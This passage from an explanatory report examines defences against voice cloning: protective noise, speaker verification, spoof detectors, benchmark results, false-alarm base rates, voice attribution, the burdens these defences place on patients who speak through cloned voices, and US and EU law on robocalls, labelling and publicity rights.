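Protective noise is meant to stop a clone from resembling the speaker. Cloning models usually depend on a speaker embedding, so AntiFake, the best-known tool, released in 2023, searches for a disturbance that makes the speaker encoder misread the voice but is hard for people to hear. In the two-number example from the first section, the voice on file was (0.6, 0.8). A disturbance that moved a new recording from (0.8, 0.6) to (1, 0) would cut its similarity to that voice from 0.96 to 0.60. The cloning model would then copy a different voice, although people would still recognise the speaker in the recording.

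In *De-AntiFake* (2025), Fan, Chen and colleagues tested three protective-noise techniques against six cloning methods, assuming, realistically, that an attacker would first try to clean the recording. Existing cleaning software neutralised a considerable part of the protection, but it also left distortions that made the clones worse, so the noise still helped somewhat. The researchers then built a cleaner that defeated the protection more effectively than the existing ones.

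*TTS-Guard* (Yue, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes De-AntiFake as having largely neutralised protective noise. It uses the same kind of disturbance instead to let a company prove that somebody has stolen its speech model. The company sends the suspect service a specially disturbed recording of one person. If the service is running the stolen model, it should answer in the voice of a second person chosen in advance. Across five speech systems, this worked on 96.4% of attempts, with 5.8% false positives, and it still worked after De-AntiFake's cleaning.

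The result shows that a disturbance can survive cleaning, but it doesn't make the speaker's defence work. The company designs its recording for one model that it knows thoroughly, and it can repeat the test. With 40 attempts, Yue and colleagues put the chance of a false accusation at no more than 0.5%. A speaker has to guess which model a stranger will use. The stranger needs only one recording that cleans up well, and can retry the same file with newer software. Noise also can't protect recordings that other people have already saved.

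## Can voice recognition and detectors tell a copy from the speaker?

Speakers can do little to stop others from copying their voices from recordings, so the remaining technical defences are up to whoever receives the audio, such as a bank or an investigator. Recipients can use speaker verification to compare the voice with one on file, or a spoof detector to look for signs of synthesis. A good clone often passes speaker verification. Spoof detectors do better, but mostly against generators like those in their training data. Clones are also so rare among ordinary calls that most alarms from even an accurate detector are false.

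### Why a good clone passes speaker verification

A bank that offers voice login first records the customer repeating a set phrase or talking freely, a step called enrolment. On later calls, speaker verification software compares the caller's voice with that recording.

Speaker verification software measures only how similar two voices are, and cloning tools are built to make them similar. Some developers train their models directly to raise the similarity score, as Zyphra did with ZONOS3-Mini. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) describes another method. Modern generators produce a different version of the same sentence each time, so developers may generate several and use speaker verification to check which ones sound like the target. A fraudster can do the same at home with a free speaker encoder and discard the versions likely to fail before contacting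 a bank.

In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often cloned voices pass speaker verification. They trained three free cloning systems on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers, and set the verification model's threshold to admit only one in 10,000 ordinary impostors. The model accepted 43.1% of the clips from a voice converter, and 56.2% and 82.7% of those from two text-to-speech systems. A threshold strict enough to stop the best clones would also have rejected many genuine speakers, because the clones' average similarity to their targets was between 0.56 and 0.68, and genuine recordings of one person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8.

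The abstract refers to commercial verification systems, but the researchers tested a model they had trained themselves, and a bank's system may do better. They also used far more speech per target than an instant clone needs. The test still shows why a low false acceptance rate is a poor guide to security, since vendors usually measure it with impostors who speak in their own voices.

The US standards agency NIST also bases its limit on impostors who make no attempt to imitate anyone. Its digital identity guidelines, revised in 2025, limit false matches for these impostors to one in 10,000. NIST addresses imitation with a separate rule that a service may use a biometric only together with a physical device, such as a registered phone or a security key. The rule exists partly because a person's face or voice is not a secret.

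In 2023 Joseph Cox of Vice used an ElevenLabs clone of his voice to get past voice recognition at Lloyds Bank in Britain and into his own account. In 2024 a BBC reporter did the same at Santander and Halifax. Both reporters already knew the personal details that a stranger would have had to find out, and the banks may have changed their systems since.

The American Bankers Association no longer treats a voice as proof of identity. Benda told senators in July 2026 that a familiar voice is not enough, and that no single "deepfake detector" can solve the problem. He described banks combining signals from the customer's device and behaviour, confirmation through a second channel, human review, and checks for audio fed directly into the call by software. Goldstein and Sattar (2026), in *The voice fraud threat to banking*, also describe voice analysis as one layer among several. They work for a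 company that sells fraud detection, so they have no reason to understate what such tools can do. Neither source gives the number of banks that still accept a voice alone.

### What a spoof detector looks for

King divides the usual spoof detector into two parts. The first turns a recording into a set of measurements, and the second, a classifier, uses them to label the recording genuine or fake. Engineers used to design the measurements by hand. Many now take them from a large model that has learned the patterns of genuine speech, then train the classifier on recordings known to be genuine or fake.

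The best detectors mostly pick up faint traces that a generator leaves in the sound wave. Listeners may not notice these traces, so detectors and people fail on different clips. In Müller and Choong's online game, fakes from commercial services fooled people most often, but the detector tested on the same material labelled more than 90% of them correctly.

A detector that learns from examples can also learn accidental features of the recordings instead of signs of fake speech. In 2017, some recordings in ASVspoof, a series of contests for spoof detectors, contained stretches of complete digital silence, which made the task trivial in some cases. Detectors that rely on a known cue are also easy to fool. One checked for the small pop that breath makes when it hits a microphone, and King points out that an attacker could add pops. He expects people to build tools that disguise generated speech,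 since misleading a detector is easier than producing perfect speech.

A bank needs both kinds of software, because a clone can pass speaker verification and a live stranger can pass a spoof detector. It can require callers to pass both checks or combine the two scores. Suppose the speaker check accepts 56% of clones and refuses 3% of genuine customers, while the detector misses 5% of clones and wrongly flags 5% of customers. If the errors are independent, 2.8% of clones pass both checks (0.56 × 0.05), but 7.9% of genuine customers fail at least one (1 − 0.97 × 0.95). The errors may well be correlated, since a better clone could be more likely to pass both checks.

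### What the benchmarks report

*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the fifth ASVspoof contest. Earlier contests used about 100 speakers recorded in a soundproof chamber, while this one used recordings that more than 4,000 people made with their own equipment. The people who supplied the fakes could test them on practice detectors and adjust them. The test contained 16 kinds of attack, none of which appeared in the training data, and the organisers compressed many of the recordings as phone networks and apps do.

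Two well-known detectors supplied by the organisers as baselines had equal error rates of 29% and 36%. The best entry trained only on the contest's data reached 8.6%, and the best that also used outside data reached 2.6%. In the track that combined detection with speaker verification, one of the organisers' baselines did about as well as the same system with its detector replaced by random guessing. The best teams did much better, and all of them combined separate speaker and spoof checks.

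An equal error rate shows how well a detector performs once somebody has found the right threshold. The organisers also fixed a threshold in advance, at about −0.64 on a standard scale. The winning detector's scores all lay between 0 and 1, so at that threshold it would have accepted every fake. Its owners could fix this by using recordings known to be real or fake to rescale the scores, but only if those recordings resembled the calls the detector later received.

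Results have improved since 2024. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper about a detector from the company Neural Defend, lists four commercial products with equal error rates between 0.38% and 0.79% on ASVspoof 5 data. According to the paper, nobody has documented which part of the data these figures cover. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026), which describes a single system for recognizing speakers and detecting fakes, reports a detection error of 3.6% on the ASVspoof 5 test set and 0.03% on another collection, SpoofCeleb. The error differs about a hundredfold between the two collections, which is a good reason to distrust any single figure.

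*Speech DF Arena* (2025) introduced a public leaderboard that pools detectors' scores from many collections of recordings and applies a single threshold, which is harder than setting one for each collection. In July 2026, *Teffic-Audio* (2026) reported a pooled error of 1.45%, ahead of three commercial detectors at 1.59% to 2.32%. The best downloadable detector, from Xiao and Dang's *VeriSpoof* (2026), had an error of 2.14%, and the next best from another team had 9.52%. Several of the collections have separate training sets that developers are free to use. For instance, Xiao and Dang's smaller model was trained on the training portions of ASVspoof 5 and other collections that the leaderboard tests. The test recordings are different, but the recording conditions are often the same, and calls from real people don't come from any of these collections.

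Xiao and Dang also tested recordings in which software had replaced only part of a genuine sentence. Their smaller model caught 78.4% of these edits when it only had to judge whether a recording was fake, and 99.6% when it first had to list any synthetic stretches and when they occurred. Such edits could matter to a bank that records customers' spoken approval of transfers, since changing one word could change the amount. The larger model can also judge whether two fakes came from the same generator, with an error rate of 6.2% for new generators of a familiar design and 15% for new designs. This could help police link calls to one gang.

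### Unfamiliar generators, noise and phone lines

Training a detector on known fakes makes it good at recognising those fakes, but King calls detecting fakes made by unseen methods the hardest problem in the field. The problem dates back to the first ASVspoof contest in 2015, when detectors were nearly perfect on familiar generators and very poor on an unfamiliar one.

Hong and colleagues tested a detector trained on the three cloning systems in their study. Its equal error rate was 0.83% on new speakers cloned by the same systems, but 24.84% on fakes from eight other text-to-speech systems, so it got about one clip in four wrong. That second test had only 326 clips, many from systems that the public could hear only in demonstrations, where developers present their best work. The detector was also trained on only three generators, compared with hundreds of sources for Xiao and Dang's larger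 model. Broader training helps, but the detector in Müller and Choong's study still fell from 94.5% accuracy overall to about 84% on two newer families of generator. One of those families, which produces speech as a sequence of codes much as ZONOS3-Mini does, now dominates among free models.

Older free detectors do far worse. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) reports that nine of 11 downloadable detectors scored between 48% and 63% on a benchmark of current audio, where guessing would score about 50%. One labelled every clip as fake. Neural Defend sells a competing product, but it plausibly attributes the low scores to old training data, since most of these detectors had trained on fakes from 2018 or earlier.

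A detector with a low average error rate can still do badly on fakes from a particular cloning model. The combined system from October 2026 had an error rate of 0.48% on fakes from XTTS and 7.74% on fakes from YourTTS, both free models that copy a voice from a short sample. A fraudster who could test both would choose YourTTS. Compression mattered less, with error rates between 2.9% and 3.5% for most kinds and 4.5% for the most heavily compressed speech.

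Background noise raises detectors' error rates more than compression does, at least until developers train for it. When Hong and colleagues added noise 10 decibels below the speech, their detector's error rate rose from 0.83% to 16.24%. Retraining it on artificially distorted recordings lowered the rate to 2.55%. Goldstein and Sattar write that real-time detectors often lose accuracy on ordinary phone calls, though they give no measurements.

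Internet calls change the voice before it reaches the detector, for example through automatic noise suppression. Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *RTCFake*, sent speech through Zoom and other popular platforms to build a collection of about 600 hours, with matching copies from before and after transmission. Their test includes platforms and kinds of noise that are missing from the training data. *AT-ADD* (2026), the report on a contest with a similar aim, describes clear gains over the baseline detectors but lists unseen generators and realistic recording conditions among the unsolved problems.

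Neural codecs, which removed watermarks in the previous section, could lead a detector to flag a real caller as a copy. They generate part of the sound themselves, so a caller's real voice could reach the bank with traces of synthesis in it. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly tested detectors on speech that a codec has compressed for legitimate reasons.

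### Putting a ceiling on the error rate

A benchmark result is a detector's average performance on recordings that someone else collected. Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models*, propose a stronger kind of evidence, an upper limit on how often a detector will miss fakes from a particular generator. The method needs only the detector's scores, so it also works on a detector whose design is secret.

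Let Z be the probability that the detector assigns to a fake clip being genuine. The detector misses the fake when Z is above ½. For any positive number t,

P(Z > ½) ≤ average of e^(t(Z − ½))

The inequality holds because the quantity on the right is never negative and is always more than 1 when the detector misses, so its average can't be smaller than the share of misses. The researchers generate thousands of fakes, split them into batches and take the largest batch average, choosing t to make that figure as small as possible. They then divide it by a safety factor, such as 0.9, in case the samples gave too low a figure by chance. The table shows the resulting limits for six generators, before and after the detector trained on a small share of each generator's output.

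| Generator | Limit on missed fakes before extra training | Limit after |
|---|---|---|
| Vosk | 13.5% | 6.9% |
| Finevoice | 14.5% | 7.2% |
| ElevenLabs | 33.1% | 20.0% |
| F5-TTS | 40.2% | 23.2% |
| Silero | 50.3% | 5.8% |
| CosyVoice | 52.4% | 26.6% |

Kushnir and colleagues put the chance that any of these limits is too low at 0.4% or less. But the limits can be much too high. Suppose a detector gives 95% of fakes a probability of 0.1 and the other 5% a probability of 0.9. It misses 5% of fakes, but the best choice of t gives a limit of 2√(0.95 × 0.05), or about 44%, because a few confident mistakes raise the average a lot. The safety factor also varied between generators, and for ElevenLabs it was 0.5, which doubled the measured value. The researchers accept that a high limit may reflect either a bad detector or a cautious calculation.

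They also ran the test for individual voices, using two cloning models. With XTTS, which had generated some of the detector's training data, the limit was below 5% for 92% of the recordings they cloned from. With F5-TTS, the limit was never below 10%, and extra training barely helped.

The same method can test ordinary changes to a recording. When the researchers cut off the high frequencies somewhat more severely than a phone line, they could guarantee an error rate below 1% for 99% of the clips. They could do so for fewer than 40% with moderate background noise and about 9% with room echo. These guarantees can help a bank compare products, but they cover only generators that the tester can run, not models released later.

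### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one call in 1,000 to a bank uses a cloned voice, and the bank's detector catches 95% of clones but also flags 5% of genuine callers. Out of 100,000 calls, 100 use a clone, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 genuine callers. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or about 1.9%, are for clones.

In general, if p is the share of calls that use a clone, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

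dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

When clones are rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of alarms that are real far more than catching more clones does. Catching every clone in the example would raise that share only from 1.9% to 2.0%. The table shows the effect of reducing false alarms for the same 100,000 calls.

| False alarm rate | Clones caught | Genuine callers flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
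| 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

The scoring rules of ASVspoof 5 assumed that 5% of recordings were fake. At that rate, about half of the alarms from the detector in the first row would be correct. A threshold based on that assumption would be much too strict for a bank's ordinary customers.

If the bank hung up on every caller who triggered an alarm, it would turn away about 53 customers for each clone it stopped. Asking flagged callers for an extra check would be much less disruptive. At two minutes each, the 5,090 checks would take staff about 170 hours, or under two hours for each clone caught. That time may be well spent on calls about large transfers but wasted on calls about opening hours. Although most alarms are false, a flagged call is about 19 times as likely to involve a clone as the average call.

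Goldstein and Sattar write that about one banking call in 750 was flagged as potentially fraudulent. As with the vendors' totals discussed earlier, false alarms alone could explain that figure, in this case if only 0.13% of genuine calls were wrongly flagged.

False alarms also affect some customers more than others. Someone who speaks through a voice clone because of illness will set off a good detector on every call, a problem the next section covers.

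### Whose voice was copied?

Spoof detectors do not identify whose voice a fake copies. Finding that out means comparing the fake with many people's voices, which is much harder than checking one claimed identity. Kato (2026), in *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, tested this on 1,168 Japanese voice actors, using about 63 hours of their published samples. Voice actors have an interest in finding copies of their voices, but they are hard to tell apart because each performs in many styles and one actor's villain can sound much like another's.

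Even with genuine recordings, the best combination of methods named the wrong actor for about 2.6% of clips. When the software had to match clips from different recording sessions, the error rate rose to 13%. Kato tried several ways of adjusting and re-ranking the scores, but none removed the remaining errors.

Kato then cloned the voices of 120 of the actors and compared each clone with about 1,100 actors on file, using two encoders, one trained mainly on English speakers and the other on Japanese voice actors. Except in the last row, the figures below are for clones made with Seed-VC, a free voice converter.

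| Outcome | English encoder | Voice-actor encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Clone scored as a match for the actor it copied | 68% | 82% |
| Clone's closest match was an innocent actor, above the threshold | 19% | 1.5% |
| Clone of somebody not on file matched an actor who was | 54% | 14% |
| Invented voice, copied from nobody, matched an actor | 17% | 12% |

A stricter threshold doesn't solve this. With the English encoder, Kato could cut wrongful matches from 19% to 0.3%, but the system then recognised only 14% of the clones. The voice-actor encoder did much better, recognising 57% of the clones with almost no wrongful matches.

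The false matches in the third row happened mainly because so many similar voices were on file that almost any new voice resembled one of them, whether or not it was synthetic. Genuine recordings of the people not on file matched an innocent actor 49% of the time on the English encoder and 17.5% on the other, about as often as their clones did. Synthesis does seem to have caused the missed clones. Encoders place synthetic speech slightly apart from real speech, so a threshold set on real recordings is wrong for clones.

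Kato describes how this could harm an honest company. The company pays one actor for permission to clone her voice, but the clone happens to resemble a second actor, who sues with a similarity score as evidence. Kato notes that no court or platform uses exactly this procedure today. The study also covers voice actors, an unusually difficult group whose error rates in a matched comparison were 1.7 to 4.3 times those for members of the public. An investigator who already suspects a particular victim also has a simpler task, though the difference between real and synthetic speech still affects the score.

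Kato proposes a system that runs a spoof detector first, uses an encoder suited to the voices in question, sets a separate threshold for each speaker and can return "don't know". A human would review the result, and the system would not enforce anything by itself. Both safeguards seem right, and they also apply to the lists of blocked celebrity voices described earlier.

### Checks that do not depend on the voice

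The alternative is to check something that a voice clone cannot supply. The right check depends on whom the criminal is deceiving, who may be a bank that gets a call from someone posing as its customer, or a customer who gets a call from someone posing as a relative, a boss or the bank.

Logging in with a registered device works well against a criminal who calls the bank. In the strongest version, the customer's phone or security key holds a secret that never leaves the device and uses it to answer a new challenge from the bank at each login, so the customer has no code to read out to a caller. Benda asks policymakers to support logins of this kind, which engineers call phishing-resistant. Codes sent by text message are weaker, because a scammer posing as the bank's fraud department can ask the customer for the code.

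A device can't protect customers who have been persuaded to make the payment themselves, because the bank sees the real customer using their own phone. Benda describes callers who get people to approve a login, install software that gives the caller control of the computer, or move their savings to a supposedly safe account.

For these calls, Benda recommends a call-back to a number already known to be genuine, such as the one printed on a bank card. A number that the caller supplies is useless, because the same gang will answer it. The customer should also place the call, because a bank that rings to confirm a payment may not get through. Goldstein and Sattar cite surveys in which about 85% of consumers no longer answer unknown numbers. The number shown on the screen is not enough to verify a caller. American phone companies attach a signed rating to calls to show how sure they are of the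 caller's right to the number, but Benda cites an analysis that found many faked calls with one of the top two ratings.

A call-back takes time, and the real relative may not pick up, so the family password is a useful fallback. The person who receives the call should ask for the password and never say it first, since a scammer could use it in a later call to someone else in the family. A frightened parent may forget to ask. A real daughter in trouble may also forget the password, so a wrong answer is a reason to call someone else, not proof of fraud. A relative who speaks through a communication aid can type the password.

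A payment delay is the only one of these checks that can still help when the victim is fully convinced. The bank holds an unusual transfer for some hours, and in that time the victim may speak to the real relative. Delays also hold up honest customers, including some with real emergencies, so banks need to limit them to payments that look risky for other reasons, such as a large sum to a new account.

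The evidence for all these checks is thin. Benda's list is advice from experience, and he cites no trial comparing families who used a password with families who did not. He cites a poll commissioned by his association, in which 96% of people who had received a fraud alert from their bank found it valuable, but this doesn't show that alerts prevent losses. The FBI's success in freezing some fraudulent transfers suggests that a few extra hours can save money, though those payments had already left the victims' accounts. Banks could learn more by delaying a random half of moderately risky payments and comparing the losses each group of customers later reported.

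## What do these defences do to people who speak through a copied voice?

A good spoof detector will flag almost every call that a person with ALS makes to her bank through a communication aid. The flag is correct, because a machine produced the speech, but the bank's staff would be wrong to conclude from it that the caller must be an impostor.

Better detectors could make this worse. Suppose that of 100,000 calls to a bank, 100 come from fraudsters using clones and 20 from customers who speak through a clone because of illness. A detector that catches 95% of synthetic speech and wrongly flags 5% of natural speech will flag about 5,100 callers. Staff who know that nearly all of them are ordinary customers will ask an extra question and carry on. A perfect detector would flag only 120 callers, 100 of them fraudsters. Staff would have good reason to distrust everyone it flagged, including the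 20 customers who are ill.

### One bank call at three stages of illness

Suppose Helen, the ALS patient from the earlier examples, set up voice login with her bank while she was healthy and made her clone from recordings from the same period. The table gives the likely result of each check, inferred from how the tools work because none of the detector tests in the previous section used impaired speech or patients' clones.

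| Helen speaks with | Speaker verification | Spoof detector | Watermark check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her natural voice | Accepts her, with rare refusals | Passes her, with occasional false alarms | Finds nothing |
| Her slurred voice | Refuses her more often as her speech changes | Uncertain | Finds nothing |
| Her clone | Probably accepts her | Probably flags her | Finds a mark if the provider adds one and it survives the phone line |

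The slurred voice causes trouble because the software compares it with a healthy one. Todd Neva had the same trouble with ElevenLabs' reading test. The bank could record Helen again, but the new recording would also go out of date as a progressive disease advanced. People with spasmodic dysphonia might pass a voice check in the good weeks after an injection and fail it in the bad ones.

A spoof detector that relies on rhythm and intonation may classify slurred speech as synthetic if it is slow and flat, but slurring may not affect a detector that relies on the faint traces generators leave in the sound. Speech made with an electrolarynx is even harder to classify, because a device produces the buzz while a person shapes the words live.

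Helen's clone is therefore more likely to pass voice login than her own voice. The tongue-cancer study offers some support, because most of its clones scored about as high on three speaker encoders as the patients' own recordings. The study did not test the clones on a bank's system, over a phone line or against a spoof detector.

A fraudster's clone of Helen's voice would give the same results in the first two columns as her own clone, so no threshold can admit her and keep him out. A watermark might distinguish the two if the bank could trace it to her ElevenLabs account, but the bank would need the company's help, and a thief with her login would still pass.

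A repaired voice contains speech from other people, so it may no longer match the one on file. If Helen uses a voice donated by her sister, her bank's software would probably reject her, and her sister's bank might accept Helen as the sister. Donors who use voice login should switch it off.

### Hang-ups and suspicious listeners

Some calls may fail before anyone runs a check. Before his brain implant, Casey Harrell managed about 6.3 words a minute with a head-controlled mouse. At that speed, a 20-word answer to a security question takes more than three minutes, and an employee who hears only silence may hang up.

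The nearest accounts come from deaf and hard-of-hearing people who described using ordinary synthetic voices in design sessions run by Atemnkeng and colleagues. One described "a lot of hang ups" while waiting for text-to-speech to work, which could mean people ending the call or just delays. Another stopped using it because listeners kept saying they could not understand the voice, which may have sounded mechanical. The same person thought some people might take offence because the user did not seem to be speaking to them directly. A cloned voice might sound less robotic, but it would not shorten the wait.

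Most families may recognise a fake by its long pauses and odd intonation, but Helen's family hears both from her every day. A criminal who cloned her voice and typed replies would sound much like her, so her family needs the family password more than most.

It helps if Helen begins by saying that she has a speech disability and uses a computer to talk, or by playing a saved sentence that says so. This explains the delay, but she has to reveal a medical condition to a stranger. A fraudster can also use the same explanation to excuse slow answers and avoid a live reading. Bank staff should respond to the statement by offering another check, and should neither refuse nor accept the caller because of it.

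### Must a patient ask permission before phoning someone?

In the United States, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 generally requires callers to get a person's consent before calling them with an artificial or prerecorded voice, particularly on a mobile phone. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the communications regulator, ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Congress was mainly worried about mass calling, but the wording also seems to cover Helen when she rings a plumber's mobile and asks about a leak through her communication aid.

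Message banking doesn't avoid the difficulty. Soundboard software lets a live operator choose which recorded clips to play on a call, and the FCC had already decided that the operator's presence doesn't exempt the call from the law. A patient who plays her own recorded greeting is doing much the same thing.

Official sources disagree about how far the law reaches. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) says a call in a cloned voice is legally a robocall only if the caller also used an autodialer, equipment that stores or generates numbers and dials them. Under that reading, Helen would have nothing to worry about. But the FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), a draft order from September, counts any call made with an artificial or prerecorded voice message. The FCC's reading is safer to plan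 around. The practical danger is small, since few people would sue a patient for phoning them, and a call to a bank's switchboard would usually fall outside a rule that mainly protects mobile and home numbers.

In August 2024, the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* proposed letting people with a speech or hearing disability use any technology to speak on the phone without first getting consent or meeting the rules on identifying the caller, as long as the calls contained no advertising. The commission decided against requiring proof of disability, which it thought burdensome and possibly an invasion of privacy, and against limiting the number of calls.

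One obstacle is that the statute allows exemptions for calls to mobiles only if the person called is not charged for them. The FCC had previously held that a call counts as charged if it uses up the person's allotted minutes. It acknowledged that a disabled caller could not be expected to know the other person's phone plan, and asked whether phone companies could solve the problem.

The FCC also asked whether scammers might abuse the exemption. They would gain little, because fraud would remain illegal and people who intend to steal money are unlikely to ask for consent first. Telemarketers have more reason to look for a loophole, but the ban on advertising excludes them. Requiring a medical certificate would mostly burden honest callers.

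The exemption still appears to be only a proposal. Shankaran (2026), the founder of CallSphere, wrote that the FCC had not finalised its 2024 proposals by May 2026. The Congressional Research Service's May 2026 review of FCC action on robocalls mentions no exemption for assistive speech. The main changes in the September draft do not include one either, although the draft would make it easier for banks to send fraud alerts. In October the commission was considering a request to loosen the rules on political robocalls, including those with AI voices, according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026).

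The same 2024 document proposed that callers disclose their use of an AI-generated voice at the start of each call, and suggested that disabled callers might be exempt. The National Consumer Law Center, an American advocacy group, urged the FCC to require specific consent for AI calls. If the FCC adopts such a rule without the exemption, patients will have to follow a procedure designed for companies.

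### The European labelling duty

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, requires companies whose systems generate synthetic audio to mark it so that software can recognise it. The Act makes an exception for systems that perform "an assistive function for standard editing", but "assistive" here refers to help with editing, such as cleaning up a recording, and not to help for disabled people. A company that supplies Helen's clone would therefore normally have to mark the clone's speech.

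Helen herself has more freedom. The Act separately requires people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose it, but this duty doesn't cover personal, non-professional activity, so she can phone her bank or her sister without announcing that the voice is synthetic. A lecturer who teaches through a cloned voice is less clearly exempt, and telling the students once would be a simple precaution.

Marking patients' speech is reasonable if nobody treats the mark as evidence of fraud. If providers left that speech unmarked, patients' accounts would become valuable to criminals.

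### Software that blocks the call

Software can block a call even when the caller has permission to make it. The *2024 Report of the Federal Communications Commission Consumer Advisory Committee* (2024) makes two recommendations that are in tension. It encourages phone companies to develop tools that block calls likely to contain AI voice cloning, and it says that spam filters which detect artificial voices should let through conversations by people who use text-to-speech. It does not explain how a filter would distinguish between them. It also calls for a way for legitimate callers to get wrong decisions corrected, which Helen would need.

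Phone companies currently mostly don't listen to calls. The committee explains that they have neither the legal right nor the technical means to monitor everything people say, so they look for suspicious calling patterns, such as very high volumes. A patient who makes three calls a day does not fit those patterns.

Newer tools do examine the conversation, and their effect on patients depends on their design. The FCC describes a Google feature, then in testing, that runs on the phone and looks for language typical of scams. Helen's synthetic voice should not trigger it, though a call about moving money might. The FCC also describes OriginStory, a technique that confirms at the moment of recording that a human is speaking and adds a signature to the audio. Speech from a communication aid could never receive that signature. If phones began warning people about unsigned speech, every call a patient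 made with such an aid would carry the warning.

### How could a patient prove that a clone is hers?

**Registering the clone with the bank.** Helen could visit a branch, or log in securely, and have the bank note that she speaks through a clone. The bank could also store a sample of it. Whoever answers her calls would need to see the note, and she would have to update the sample if she changed voice-cloning provider. Storing the sample is riskier, because if the bank accepts it as proof of identity, anyone who clones Helen's voice from the same old recordings can get in, and the cloned-voice alarm that might have caught them is turned off for her account. The note is safer if it tells staff to ignore how the caller sounds and use a different check. But it is still health information, and a list of customers with serious illnesses would be useful to a thief.

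**A signed credential on the device.** The communication aid could sign each call with a secret key it holds, so that the bank's software could confirm that the speech came from Helen's registered device. Aid makers, phone companies and banks would all have to agree on a standard and adopt it. Experience with signed phone numbers suggests this would be slow. The FCC first ordered phone companies to sign calls in 2020, but according to the Congressional Research Service, only about 45% of calls carry the highest of the ratings described earlier, partly because older networks cannot pass the signature along.

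That system verifies the number and not the voice, so Helen's synthetic voice does not lower her rating. An FCC proposal from October 2025 would add verified information about the caller's identity to the highest rating, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). Helen's name could then appear on the other person's screen before she typed anything. But either kind of signature shows only which phone or device made the call, and a carer or thief may be the one typing. A credential that identified its holder as disabled would also need somebody to check disabilities, which the FCC wanted to avoid, and criminals would try to obtain one.

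The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 set up relay services, in which an operator typically reads a caller's typed words aloud to the other person. A bank needs only to train its staff not to hang up on these calls. Because the operator speaks naturally, a spoof detector has no synthetic speech to flag. However, Helen does not speak in her own voice on the call, and a stranger hears her account details. The operator does not verify her identity, so the bank still needs to do so.

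Letting customers log in without a voice check is the best remedy for banking, because it also helps people whose voice is slurred, hoarse or missing. The customer approves the call or payment on a registered phone or with a security key, and the bank doesn't use their voice to identify them.

The bank has to make sure that a customer who speaks through a copied voice can use its login. If she types with her eyes, she may not finish entering a code before it expires, and face recognition may fail when illness weakens her face or a breathing mask covers it. She needs longer time limits and a login that works with her communication aid. The main new risk is that whoever helps with the device may learn the PIN. While she is well, she and the bank can agree that payments above a set limit must wait a day or be confirmed by a second person, preferably not the carer who sets up her device.

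## Which laws require consent to copy a living person's voice?

Laws on copied voices mostly regulate public or commercial uses of a clone, and few regulate making one. Suppose that, without his flatmate Maya's consent, Daniel clones her voice from her holiday videos and sends two friends a message in which she seems to say she is quitting her job. The friends believe it for an evening. In most countries, Maya would struggle to find a law that Daniel had broken.

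The encyclopedia article *No Fakes Act* explains that the United States has no federal right of publicity (the right to control commercial use of one's identity) and that state protection varies. Americans therefore rely on a mix of state publicity rights, newer digital replica statutes, contract, copyright and biometric data laws.

### The right of publicity

In the 1980s Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing one of her hits in a car commercial, but her agent refused. The agency then hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler as possible. It had permission to use the song and didn't use Midler's name, picture or recordings, but in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988) a federal appeals court held that Midler could still sue. Under California's judge-made law, a seller who deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely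 known voice to sell a product has taken something that belongs to the singer.

Midler was famous, the imitation was deliberate, and Ford used it to sell cars. Maya's case shares only the deliberate imitation. California also has a statute that protects everyone's voice in advertising, but the court read it as covering only a person's actual voice, and the commercial used the backing singer's. A company that builds a clone from someone's recordings would find it harder to argue that it used somebody else's voice.

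The table compares the main state laws with the federal bill described below. The First Amendment is the US constitutional guarantee of free speech.

| Law | Whose voice | Consent | Main exemptions | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Civil Code, section 3344 | Anyone's, in advertising or merchandise | Prior consent | News, public affairs, sport, political campaigns | The person |
| New York Civil Rights Law, sections 50 and 51 | Any living person's, in advertising or trade | Written consent | News, and much art and comment | The person |
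| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Anyone's, real or simulated | Authorisation | News, criticism, satire and similar uses that the First Amendment protects | The person, or a recording artist's exclusive label |
| NO FAKES bill, 2026 | Anyone's, in a realistic replica made public | Signed licence describing the uses | News, documentary, parody, fleeting uses | Whoever holds the right |

A lawsuit against Suno, an AI music company, may settle whether the right of publicity applies when a company's customers choose whom to imitate. The singer Jason Isbell and several other musicians filed the proposed class action in Massachusetts (Law360, *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*). The musicians rely on the laws of more than a dozen states, according to *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026), a newsletter summary of press reports. They argue that users can type an artist's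 name and get songs that evoke that artist. Suno answers that the prompt is the user's act, that its software replaces artists' names with descriptions of a genre, and that nobody owns a style.

The argument about style may be the hardest for the musicians to answer, because *Midler* protected a recognisable voice and not a way of singing. Evidence that listeners name the same singer unprompted would help them more than a general resemblance to her records. On 25 November 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the case, but only because the musicians had filed a new complaint the day before that added 16 more acts. Suno can make the same arguments against the new complaint.

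### Statutes written for digital replicas

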